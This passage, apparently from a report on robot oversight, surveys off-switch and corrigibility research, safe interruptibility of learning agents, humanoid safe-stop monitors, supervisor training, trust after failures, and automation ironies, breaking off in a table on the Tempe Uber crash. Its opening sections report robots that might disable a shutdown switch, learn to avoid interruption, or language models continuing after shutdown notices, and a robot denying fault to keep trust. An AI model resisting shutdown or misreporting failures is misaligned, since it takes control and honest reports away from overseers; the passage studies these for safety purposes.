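Another objection is that the robot's uncertainty may not last. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* points out that a robot could learn what people want by watching them, and might prefer this to letting them shut it down. Once it had learned all it could, it would have no reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. In their game, the robot can learn about the objective only from the person's decision. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

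This would matter less if the robot had learned people's preferences correctly, because there would be little to correct. But Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that programming errors in the robot's model of those preferences can remove its reason to obey. For example, if the software has no way to represent sentimental value, more evidence may only make the robot surer that old letters are rubbish. It would then interpret each press of the switch as the owner's mistake. *Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions under which a robot of this kind is guaranteed to shut down when it should. They include that the person never asks for a stop when carrying on would be better and that the robot knows what the person has observed, neither of which could be guaranteed in most homes or factories.

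### Putting the stop above the task

Carey argues for systems that obey under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works correctly. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proposes separate objectives in a strict order that ranks deferring to people and preserving their access to the switch above the task. With this ranking, no benefit from throwing away the papers could make up for ignoring a stop, so the owner's error rate would no longer matter. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task.

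However, a car built this way would also obey the toddler, so designers have to decide who can give the command. For instance, the car could accept only a signed message from an authorised remote control. Deciding who can give the command is much easier than describing everything an owner might want.

In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the machine instead learns from rewards when to act and when to defer. The off-switch game is a special case of this model. This approach could suit a robot that has to make many such choices, but how reliably it obeyed would depend on its training.

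Thorstad doubts that the wider problem is as serious as many researchers believe. Staying on may help a machine achieve one goal, but the machine may also have other goals, such as respecting people's wishes, that count against resisting shutdown. In tests, some language models have kept working after a shutdown notice, but clearer instructions greatly reduced or eliminated this. Thorstad also argues that the proposed technical solutions make machines perform worse, so designers should be sure they need them.

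These models also assume that the machine compares expected values. Neth notes that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to this, and the same is true of a VLA trained to copy demonstrations. The off-switch game is therefore a poor guide to whether today's robots will resist being stopped. It is more useful as a warning about planning software that would pursue a fixed objective with great confidence.

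### What interruptions teach a learning robot

Stopping a robot that learns on the job can also change what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot trained by reinforcement learning. In this method, a machine tries actions and learns to favour those that earn more reward. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, the more important job. But half the time it is raining, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Working outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting boxes, and the robot learns to stay indoors.

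Nobody meant to teach the robot this bias, and in another setting it could lead a robot to block its stop button or work where its supervisor can't reach it. Orseau and Armstrong call a learning system safely interruptible if any such bias disappears over time, so that the system ends up acting as though nobody would interrupt it again.

Whether this happens can depend on one term in the learning rule. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value of an action from the reward it earns plus the value of what comes next:

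Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action
Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

γ is a discount for later rewards. If we ignore it and anything that happens after the box is delivered, Q-learning gives going outside a value of 1, because the best next action is to carry a box. That value stays at 1 no matter how often someone interrupts the robot. Sarsa averages the boxes carried with the shutdowns and gets 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 for sorting. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if, after an interruption, its update uses the action the robot's own policy would have chosen instead of the one the person imposed.

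They also proved that an idealised agent, which learns to act optimally in any environment with fixed, computable rules, can be made safely interruptible. Nobody could build this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that any sufficiently intelligent machine must resist interruption.

The guarantees come with an awkward condition. If people always interrupt the robot at the same point, it never finds out what lies beyond. Orseau and Armstrong therefore have the robot ignore some presses of the button at random, less and less often as it learns. In one version, a press works with probability

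1 − c / √n

where n is the number of times the robot has been in that situation and c is a constant of at most 1. If c is 1, the button works 90% of the time after 100 visits and 99% of the time after 10,000. That would be unacceptable for an emergency stop on a machine that could hurt someone. A designer would have to make every press work and accept that the robot might never learn some parts of the task.

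The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also cover only systems with a finite number of situations. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can be made safe in the same way. Scheduled stops are another unsolved problem. If a robot is going to be switched off at 2 a.m. every night, it should plan for this and put down any bowl it is holding first.

Training methods that use takeovers rely on the opposite principle, that the robot should learn from an intervention. This is usually right, since most takeovers happen because the robot was doing something wrong. But the robot should learn nothing from a shutdown because of rain. The software can't tell the reason from the stop alone, so supervisors would need to record it.

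### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Pressing the emergency stop on a fixed industrial arm cuts the power and halts all motion. A humanoid needs power to balance and control its joints. Without it, the robot collapses, perhaps onto someone, as Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* (2026) explains. Freezing the joints isn't necessarily better, since a legged robot that freezes mid-stride may also fall.

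Under IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, an emergency stop normally either cuts the power immediately (category 0) or stops the machine and then cuts the power (category 1). Gao and colleagues note that the power can stay on if this prevents a further hazard and the machine monitors that it is standing still.

A humanoid therefore needs a fallback controller, a program that takes over and brings the robot into a stable position when someone presses the button. This makes the stop less independent than the one on a fixed arm, because the fallback needs working motors, sensors and software. A fault in one of these may be why someone pressed the button. Gao and colleagues describe a "fallback ladder", a ranked set of responses from which the robot uses one that doesn't depend on the failed part.

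### Predicting whether a stop will work

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens have studied when a fallback of this kind succeeds. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM, a method for training a neural network to predict whether a humanoid could stop safely from its current position and motion. The researchers' fallback brings the robot to a standing posture, with both feet firmly on the ground and its arms at its sides. Operators can then attach a support harness and turn off the power.

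For each state x of the robot, the network estimates

V(x) = probability that the fallback reaches the standing posture within a time limit, with no fall, forbidden collision or joint pushed past its limit

The robot counts as safely stoppable if V(x) is above a chosen threshold. Measuring V(x) directly would mean stopping a real robot thousands of times and letting it fall or hit things, so Sun and colleagues used a simulator:

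1. They recorded the robot's states while it did its normal task.
2. They loaded sampled states into the simulator, ran the fallback from each one and labelled it safe or unsafe.
3. They trained the network on these labels and looked for the kinds of states where its predictions were worst.
4. They recorded new runs, sampled those kinds of states more densely, and trained the network again.

The repeated search is useful because most states are easy to classify. A robot walking across an empty floor can nearly always stop, so thousands of such examples add little. After 17 rounds, the network recognised 87.9% of unsafe states in simulation. A network trained on about the same number of evenly spaced states recognised 78.3%. However, those states came from 30 runs and PRISM's came from 54, so some of the improvement may come from the greater variety. A network trained on evenly spaced states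 from all 54 runs recognised 89.2%, but it used 12,564 labelled states instead of 7,339.

The robot was a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid a little over four feet tall. It had to pick up an object from a conveyor cart, carry it to another area and put it down. Walking was mostly safe, and most of the danger came when the robot was picking up the object or putting it down. In a typical failure, the robot's legs stayed still but its upper body hit something during the stop. The fallback had no information about nearby equipment, so it could move an arm into an obstacle on the way to the standing posture.

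Failed stops were common in this task, though Sun and colleagues describe them as rare in normal operation. The fallback failed from about 28% of the evenly sampled states in simulation and about 35% of the states recorded on the real robot. A person who pressed the stop button at a random moment would have had roughly a one in three chance of causing a collision or a fall.

### Warning the operator

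PRISM currently works as a monitor that alerts a human operator when the robot may be unable to stop safely. Sun gave the example of a robot approaching a conveyor belt with a worker nearby. The operator might want to stop the robot or move it somewhere less risky. If the warning is correct, pressing the stop button could cause an accident, so it may be safer to let the robot put down what it is carrying and step back first. Sun and colleagues also suggest that the monitor could trigger the fallback itself, just before the robot enters a state from which it can't stop safely.

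In a test on five new runs by the real robot, the network caught 94.1% of unsafe states but correctly recognised only 70% of safe ones. If 35% of states are unsafe, the operator would see a warning about half the time, and more than a third of the warnings would be false. Sun and colleagues regard this caution as desirable because a missed danger is far worse than any single false alarm, but an operator who sees a warning half the time may stop paying attention to them. The test's labels came from stops replayed in the simulator, so it shows how well the network's predictions matched the simulator's, and the simulator could be wrong about how the real robot would stop.

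With the threshold at its strictest setting in simulation, the network caught 99.4% of unsafe states but recognised only 62% of safe ones. Sun and colleagues argue, prematurely, that detection above 99% meets the requirements of SIL 2, a level on an industrial scale of how reliably a safety function must work. SIL 2 allows a safety function that operates only occasionally to fail at most once in every 100 times it is needed, and the network missed almost 6% of unsafe states in the real robot's runs. The standards also cover the hardware and the way engineers develop the software, so a detection rate alone can't satisfy them.

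When Sun and colleagues increased the floor friction in the simulator, the share of unsafe states rose from 30.5% to 36.8%, and the network caught only 74.7% of them, down from 88.8%. On a floor with more grip, the robot's feet no longer slip slightly as it slows down, so it can tip over. The network had been trained on states from more slippery floors. The same mismatch between training and use affects a robot's estimates of when to ask for help. Changes to the robot's joints and motors made almost no difference.

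### When no safe stop is possible

A robot may receive a stop command when it is already too late to stay upright. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) presents a system that makes two separate estimates of whether a stop is feasible, one from the recorded results of earlier stops and one from an analysis of the robot's physical state. The robot attempts to stop only if both are favourable. Otherwise, it lets itself fall while its joints resist the movement to soften the fall. The system is designed to work across different tasks without retraining, unlike PRISM, which Sun and colleagues trained for one task in one place.

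In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that takes over when a fall is unavoidable. It spreads the impact over a longer time and more of the body, and protects fragile parts. They tested it on a real humanoid that fell forwards off a step, backwards, sideways, and while running at 3 metres per second. The aim was to limit damage to the robot, and a fall that does the robot little damage could still injure a child standing next to it.

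Designers can also reduce the number of states from which a stop fails. Sun and colleagues propose using the failures they found to improve the fallback, or adding a recovery policy that first moves the robot to a state from which it can stop. Until such methods are reliable, the robot's owner can take the simpler precaution of keeping people out of reach while it picks things up and puts them down, if that is when stops mostly fail.

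## How can people be trained to supervise a robot?

A supervisor who gets a warning from a monitor like PRISM still has to decide whether to stop the robot, move it somewhere less risky, or wait. To supervise well, a person has to know what the robot can do and where it fails, notice when it is failing, and act in time. The bowl robot's supervisor, for instance, has to know about the left gripper's shallow holds and spot one early enough to take over.

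Supervisors also need to understand their own attention and trust. Ebnali, Lamb and Fathi (2020), in *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars*, say drivers should learn how other activities reduce their awareness of the road, and how too much or too little trust affects their driving. They doubt that owner's manuals can teach this, because manuals mostly cover basic operation and owners are unlikely to read them thoroughly. Cross-training, in which a person and a robot swap roles, teaches people how the robot usually behaves, but if the robot works well during the session, they learn little about how it fails.

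### Letting trainees see the machine fail

Seeing a machine fail affects people more than being warned that it can. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The researchers taught 23 engineering students to find and repair faults by hand, then had them practise with the aid and warned them all that it could fail. The aid worked perfectly throughout practice for about half of the students, but it missed two of the ten faults for the rest, and the researchers made sure those students noticed.

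In the test that followed, the aid detected nine faults in a row and then missed one. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice the missed fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults during practice. Those who had seen it miss faults had also checked the system more often while the aid was silent, about 19 times a minute instead of 14.

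When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the two groups did about equally well. The warned students had learned from one real failure what the others had learned during practice. The benefit of this training is that people experience their first failure where a mistake does no harm.

The training didn't make the students more careful in general. At the end of the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. An earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe had the opposite result. The aid gave wrong diagnoses during practice, and students then checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but they monitored the system no more closely when the aid was silent.

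People can therefore trust one function of a machine and distrust another, which is sensible if the functions differ in reliability. But a trainer who wants people to be careful about every function has to show each one failing. Suppose the bowl robot asks for help when it is unsure and proposes a grip for approval. A trainee who has seen it fail to ask for help may learn to watch it when it isn't asking, but still approve bad grips.

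Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, had 88 engineering students do a similar task. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Among students who had not seen it fail before, 20.4% accepted this final wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had. The number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference.

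Of the eleven students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to reject it, but four of those five seem not to have taken the readings in. A supervisor could similarly check the camera at every handover, as the rules require, and still miss a shallow grip. Trainers could test for this by stopping a session and asking what the supervisor has just seen, much as Reichenbach and colleagues did.

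*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier research, concludes that simple practice doesn't overcome poor monitoring, even in experts, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent people from following wrong advice. In the experiments above, seeing failures reduced errors, but some students still made them, which fits the review's conclusion if "prevent" means "prevent completely". The experiments also tested people within hours of the first failure they saw, so the results don't show how long the extra caution lasts.

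Being good at a job helps a person supervise a robot doing it, but it isn't enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Someone who is excellent at stacking bowls by hand may also need separate training in the mistakes the robot makes.

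### Showing people the moments that matter

A trainer can't demonstrate what a learned policy would do in every possible situation. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, argue that this is unnecessary because most of a robot's choices hardly affect the outcome. They propose showing people only the critical states, the situations in which the choice of action matters most. To find them, software compares the best action with the average one:

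gap = value of the best action − average value of all actions

A state is critical if the gap between the best movement's chance of success and the average for all the movements is above a chosen threshold. Suppose the bowl robot can make four movements while its arm crosses open space, and its chances of finishing the task after each are 90%, 89%, 88% and 85%. The average is 88%, so the gap is 2 percentage points. In the middle of a handover, the chances might be 90% if the right gripper keeps hold and 10%, 20% and 20% for the other movements. The average is 35%, so the gap is 55 points. With a threshold of 30 points, the software would show the trainee the handover and leave out the movement through open space.

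The calculation requires an estimate of each action's value. Robots trained by reinforcement learning often have one, but a VLA that only copies demonstrations does not. RECAP trains a network to estimate how close a robot is to finishing its task, and that network might provide the value estimate.

The person first looks at what the robot does in the states it treats as critical. If any of its actions are wrong, they can refuse to use it. Otherwise, they use what they have seen to decide when to take over. For example, if a driverless car's list of critical states includes red lights and pedestrians on crossings, and the car acts correctly in both, its passenger can leave those to the car. If the list omits pedestrians who cross away from marked crossings, the passenger should take over when one steps out.

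Huang and colleagues tested how 72 people responded to such lists, using the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. Some people saw a correct set of critical states, and others saw a set with an error. A comparison group learned only that the policy won 95% of its games. People who saw the policy make a wrong move in a critical state trusted it much less. But when a critical state was missing from the set, trust did not fall significantly. This is a problem for the method, because a missing state should prompt a passenger to take over.

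Almost half of the people who had seen a correct set of critical states still chose to take over in critical situations that the policy could handle. In another study, with trained policies, Huang and colleagues report that seeing critical states gave people more appropriate trust than watching the robot over time. A trainer might also ask trainees to write down the moments they consider critical before they see the robot's list, so that gaps are easier to spot.

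### Practising a takeover

Knowing when to take over is of little use to someone who can't find the controls. Ebnali and colleagues compared ways of preparing 84 people who had little or no experience with highly automated cars. One group had no preparation and another watched a video. The other two practised takeovers in virtual reality (VR), using either a game controller or a steering wheel and pedals. Preparation took about an hour. Everyone then rode in a simulated level 3 car and watched a nature programme until the car gave them ten seconds to take over because something was blocking the lane. The results were:

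| Preparation | Score on a knowledge test | Average time to take over on the first critical request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 4.63 seconds |
| Video | 46% | 3.72 seconds |
| VR with a game controller | 63% | 2.94 seconds |
| VR with a steering wheel and pedals | 66% | 2.83 seconds |

At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 50 metres in 1.8 seconds, the difference in response time between people with no preparation and those who had practised with a wheel. Response times also varied much more among unprepared people, with a standard deviation of 2.23 seconds compared with 0.95, and the slowest responses are the most likely to end in a crash. The group that had practised with a wheel and pedals also kept the car steadier in its lane after taking over, which suggests that people should train on the controls they will use.

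These advantages soon disappeared, and by the second critical request the groups took over about equally fast. As with the life-support system, unprepared people learn quickly from experience, so training mainly helps the first time.

The drivers practised responding to a spoken request, so the study did not measure how well they would notice a failure the car had missed. Their average age was 24, and they drove soon after training. Ebnali and colleagues point out that critical takeovers are too rare for drivers to become skilled through normal use, and suggest periodic refresher training.

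### Keeping up manual skill

*The digital scalpel*, an article about AI in surgery, warns that surgeons could lose skills by relying on AI, a problem pilots have had with autopilots for decades. Autopilots made flying much safer, but pilots who relied on them heavily lost some of their manual skill and awareness. The article argues that surgeons must keep up their basic operating skills because AI won't always be available.

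In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration responded to a rise in manual handling errors by advising airlines to emphasise hand-flying more in training and to let pilots practise it on ordinary flights when their workload was low. The European Union's aviation regulator issued similar advice that year. Since 2019, US airlines have also had to train pilots in simulators to recover by hand from stalls and other upsets. This complements the regular practice pilots get on ordinary flights, which almost never include the emergencies in which they most need the skill.

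In experiments on supervision, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) found that people had trouble returning to manual work after using the most automated of the aids tested.

People who supervise robots will get less practice at taking over as the robots improve. Suppose one person supervises ten robots that each do 200 tasks a day. If 1% of tasks need a takeover, the supervisor handles 20 a day. If the rate falls to 0.01%, they handle one every five days, and a particular kind of failure might come up only a few times a year. The owner could have the supervisor teleoperate a robot for part of each shift to make up for the lost practice, which would also produce demonstrations for training the robots. Supervisors would need a simulator to practise handling rarer and more dangerous failures. Neither kind of practice would stop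 a supervisor's attention from lapsing during a long, uneventful shift.

### Knowing when to wait

Taking over too early can also do harm. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), a study from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, examined when people with different levels of experience step in. The 27 participants supervised a tracked robot as it explored four simulated tunnels. In each tunnel, they could intervene once by giving the robot a waypoint, a place on the map to drive to. Everyone saw the same recording until they intervened. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to measure how much area the robot would have covered.

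The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced participants, who gave the robot time to recover by itself. Expertise accounted for about 10% of the variation in timing that was left after setting aside the effects of the tunnel (partial eta squared = 0.10). The choice of tunnel had a partial eta squared of 0.31, so the situation mattered more than the supervisor's experience.

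Most people placed their waypoint close to the robot, but experienced participants were more consistent and directed the robot away from trouble. Novices and intermediate participants often directed it in an unhelpful direction, and in one tunnel they sent it into the narrow passage where it would get stuck. The effect of expertise on waypoints was smaller, at 0.07.

The robot explored significantly more area after an intermediate or experienced participant intervened than it did alone, but not after a novice intervened. In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with help from any group. Its only serious mistake in that tunnel came near the end of the mission, and few people recognised it.

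The novices didn't realise how little they had helped. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence out of 10, novices averaged 7.0, experienced participants 6.8 and intermediate participants 4.2. Trainers therefore shouldn't rely on trainees to say whether they are ready. Most participants, especially novices, also said they would prefer the robot to ask for help, so that they wouldn't have to decide when it needed help, the judgment they were worst at.

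These results are tentative because only five participants were experienced. The statistical tests also treated the 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four, which tends to make differences look more certain than they are. The published figures for waypoints are inconsistent. The reported test found that the effect of expertise was the same in every tunnel, but the sums of squares used to calculate it imply that the effect varied.

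Waiting is not always the expert choice, either. In these tunnels, a stuck robot lost only time. But if a supervisor waits to see whether a robot recovers its hold on a glass bowl, the bowl may break, and if they wait while an arm moves towards someone's face, that person may be injured. Training should teach people which failures a robot often recovers from and how much harm it could do while they wait.

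### How trust changes after a failure

Trust affects how closely people watch a robot and how soon they step in. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, trust fell sharply after one wrong diagnosis and recovered slowly over the next ten correct ones. Trust may fall further after some kinds of failure than after others.

Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people videos of a robot that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before each video, people bet two dollars on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence. The researchers combined the bet and the rating into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot). The score fell by an average of 3.4 points after the robot failed to pick up the bottle and by 2.5 after it froze. It fell by 0.7 after the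 robot threw away a stapler instead, and didn't fall after it threw away a reusable flask. In the flask video, 42% of viewers thought the robot had succeeded. After correction for multiple tests, the evidence that the type of failure mattered was weak.

If the pattern is real, people are most forgiving of a robot that moves smoothly but does the wrong thing. For a robot that hands out medicine, picking up the wrong bottle is far more dangerous than fumbling the right one. Training should include these smoothly executed mistakes, because people are less likely to learn from them on their own.

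Trust also came back quickly. People who saw a failure followed by two successes averaged 3.9 on the scale. That record alone suggests a success rate of about 60%, which justifies betting on the robot over a coin, but not with that much confidence.

What a robot says after a failure can also affect how much people trust it. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* by Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), 54 people solved puzzles with a robot that failed three times. Sometimes it carried on as if nothing had happened. Sometimes it said that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to fix it if necessary. At other times it named the mistake, apologised and, where necessary, corrected it. When the robot failed to pick up a piece or put one in the wrong place, people trusted it more if it acknowledged a problem, and a specific explanation did not raise trust significantly more than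 a vague one. When it only froze for 15 seconds, acknowledging this made no reliable difference.

Tabatabaei and colleagues also compared people who saw the same failure three times with people who saw three different ones. Trust didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people rated the robot as less intelligent when its second failure differed from its first. A supervisor can use the variety of failures to decide when to watch a robot. If it always fails by dropping bowls at the handover, the supervisor needs to watch it then, but a robot that fails in several ways needs watching throughout.

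### Raising trust or calibrating it

Designers can increase people's trust in a robot without making it any more reliable. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, asked people to imagine working in a hospital where robots deliver medicine. In each of 60 rounds, they could send a robot alone or steer it themselves. A robot working alone succeeded 75% of the time, and after a failure it gave one of four kinds of message. The researchers used people's choices to estimate whether their trust was high or low at each point, and how likely each message was to change it:

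| Message after a failure | Chance that high trust stayed high | Chance that low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, such as blaming the room information | 88% | 0% |
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation, including what staff were doing about it | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

Denial was the best way to keep trust high, and a long explanation was the best way to repair it. These estimates are rough because they come from only 16 people.

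The scoring system shows why high trust was a bad aim. People earned 50 points when a robot delivered successfully alone, lost 100 when it failed, and earned 30 for steering it themselves. Sending the robot alone was therefore worth an average of

0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × (−100) = 12.5 points

This is less than half of what people earned by steering. The robot would have had to succeed about 87% of the time for sending it alone to match steering. Steering took more effort, which the points didn't reflect, but anyone trying to maximise their score should have steered every time. According to the estimates, people whose trust was high sent the robot alone in all of the simple deliveries and 91% of the complex ones. A denial that kept their trust high also kept them choosing the option that earned fewer points. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials that shift blame from a robot that is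 at fault.

People's trust in a robot should match its reliability. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, recommend comparing what people believe a robot can do with what it has been shown to do. One test is whether people's trust differs between a robot that grips successfully 60% of the time and one that succeeds 90% of the time. Another is whether they realise that a robot that grips well may still be bad at handing things over. The researchers also recommend measuring how often people step in or override the robot, because trust ratings can be misleading. In a study they cite, people rated an obviously malfunctioning home robot as less trustworthy but still did what it asked. Some of its requests involved private information or actions that couldn't be undone.

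### Introducing people to a robot's limits

Most buyers of a household robot won't get the kind of training the students in these experiments received. Pagliarani and colleagues note that drivers of partly automated cars often learn the system's limits by watching it fail in their first few drives. The researchers propose "capability onboarding", in which people experience a robot's limits in structured first sessions before they use it unsupervised.

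A session with the bowl robot might start with the owner predicting how often it will succeed with plastic bowls, glass bowls and a wet counter. The robot would then attempt each task, using unbreakable substitutes for the glass bowls. The owner would see a dropped bowl, a wrong bowl and a failure the robot didn't notice, and would practise taking over in each case. Afterwards, the owner would predict the success rates again. If the new predictions were still far too high, the robot would keep its narrower permission, and the owner would need more practice.

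The proposal is plausible because some evidence supports its parts. Seeing failures made students more alert, and practice made drivers faster. But Pagliarani and colleagues did not test onboarding, and the student and driver experiments used screens and simulators, mostly with young adults. They don't show whether an hour with a household robot would prevent accidents, or whether an older person with limited movement could take over in time.

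The effect of onboarding may also fade. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that people may become overconfident after many uneventful handovers while the hardware wears out. A software update can also change how a robot behaves, while the owner still relies on what they saw in the first session. Onboarding, like R2-VLA's threshold trials, would then need repeating. Visitors and children in the house would have had no onboarding.

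The quality of training could also be a problem. Ebnali and colleagues cite research on car dealerships which found that the effectiveness of training varied greatly with who gave it and how. A company that sells robots has little reason to use a customer's first hour to show what its product does badly. Pagliarani and colleagues observe that home robots are currently sold with friendly faces and carefully chosen videos, which build trust before anyone has seen what the robots can do.

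In a convincing trial, researchers would randomly assign new owners to either onboarding or an ordinary demonstration. After several months and at least one major update, the researchers would stage a harmless failure in each home and record who noticed it and how quickly they stepped in.

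## Does human supervision work in practice?

Training can prepare a supervisor to step in, but it can't ensure that they are watching at the right moment or have time to act. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that better automation can make the supervisor's job harder. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, but the argument applies equally well to robots.

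### What automation leaves to people

Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to an operator, who mostly watches for faults and takes over when one occurs. Taking over requires skill, and people lose skills they don't use. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. After months of only watching, the experienced operator may do no better than the beginner. Handling a fault also takes more skill than normal operation.

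Someone who takes over suddenly also knows less about the current situation. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to act at once doesn't have that time to prepare.

Watching is difficult too. Bainbridge, citing laboratory research on vigilance, says that even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm could alert them to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and uses more information, the person can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results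 look acceptable.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. The paper contains little data on the size of these effects, but later experiments have measured some of them.

### Better routine work, worse failures

A later meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. The tasks included process control, air traffic control and supervising drones. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions from least to most automated and calculated how closely people's results followed that ranking. A correlation of +1 means that a measure rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means that it fell with every increase. The averages were:

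| Measure | Number of experiments | Correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore helped while it worked and made things worse when it failed, as Bainbridge had argued. The fall in workload was not quite statistically significant. Of the 18 experiments, the one in which Li, Wickens and colleagues had people control a simulated robot arm showed the largest gain in routine performance and the largest loss of awareness.

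The tradeoff looked sharpest when automation chose actions rather than only analysing information. In the six experiments where it did, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. A likely reason is that choosing actions makes people keep track of what is going on. If so, people supervising a VLA would probably lose track, because it leaves them no action to choose. But the −0.90 correlation is less reliable than it looks, because the results for individual experiments suggest that only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown.

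The overall pattern also has exceptions. Of the nine experiments that tested how people performed after the automation failed, five found that more automation made them perform worse and three found no effect. The analysis counted only whether differences were statistically significant, not how large they were. Most of the participants were students, and none had been trained by seeing the automation fail. That kind of training made a large difference to the students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment.

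Research on partly automated cars is also mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found drivers glanced away from the road much more often when the automation was on, while others did not. Results also differ on whether the automation changes drivers' mental workload.

Some drivers supervise actively. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 people who used Tesla's driver assistance systems, which need constant supervision. Drivers said they took over when they expected the car to fail, when it steered erratically or when a passenger was uncomfortable. But the interviewees were mostly male enthusiasts from online forums, and they were describing their own behaviour. Earlier research on Tesla users found that some drove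 hands-free, tricked the steering-wheel sensor or slept. Both kinds of behaviour are consistent with Bainbridge's argument, since drivers have more reason to watch a car that often makes mistakes than one that rarely does.

Good supervisors can also hide a machine's faults. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) describes interviews with 26 safety drivers, who sit in self-driving test cars to prevent accidents. The drivers had learned to brake or take over early because they knew where the software was weak. These habits prevent accidents, but they can also lead the company and regulators to think the software is more reliable than it is.

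### Following a robot that has already failed

People may also follow a machine they have good reason to doubt. In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested this by staging a fire. A robot first led each participant to a meeting room. For half of them, it made obvious mistakes on the way. Artificial smoke then filled the corridor and set off an alarm. When participants came out, the robot was pointing to an exit they had not used, although they could have left the way they came in.

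All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had seen it make a mistake a few minutes earlier. This surprised the researchers, because in their previous experiments with simulated emergencies on a screen, people had tended to stop trusting a robot after a mistake. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot's failures were more obvious, but even when it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people did not leave the way they had come in.

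The participants may have guessed that the fire was staged, and following a robot in an experiment carries little risk. They were also visitors, with no responsibility for supervising the robot. Still, the result suggests that people under time pressure may follow a robot's directions even when they have just seen it fail. People similarly obeyed the malfunctioning home robot that Pagliarani and colleagues mention, even though they distrusted it.

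### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had an operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the investigation report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last few seconds from the car's data and cameras:

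| Seconds before impact | Self-driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Had not yet detected the pedestrian | Looked down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
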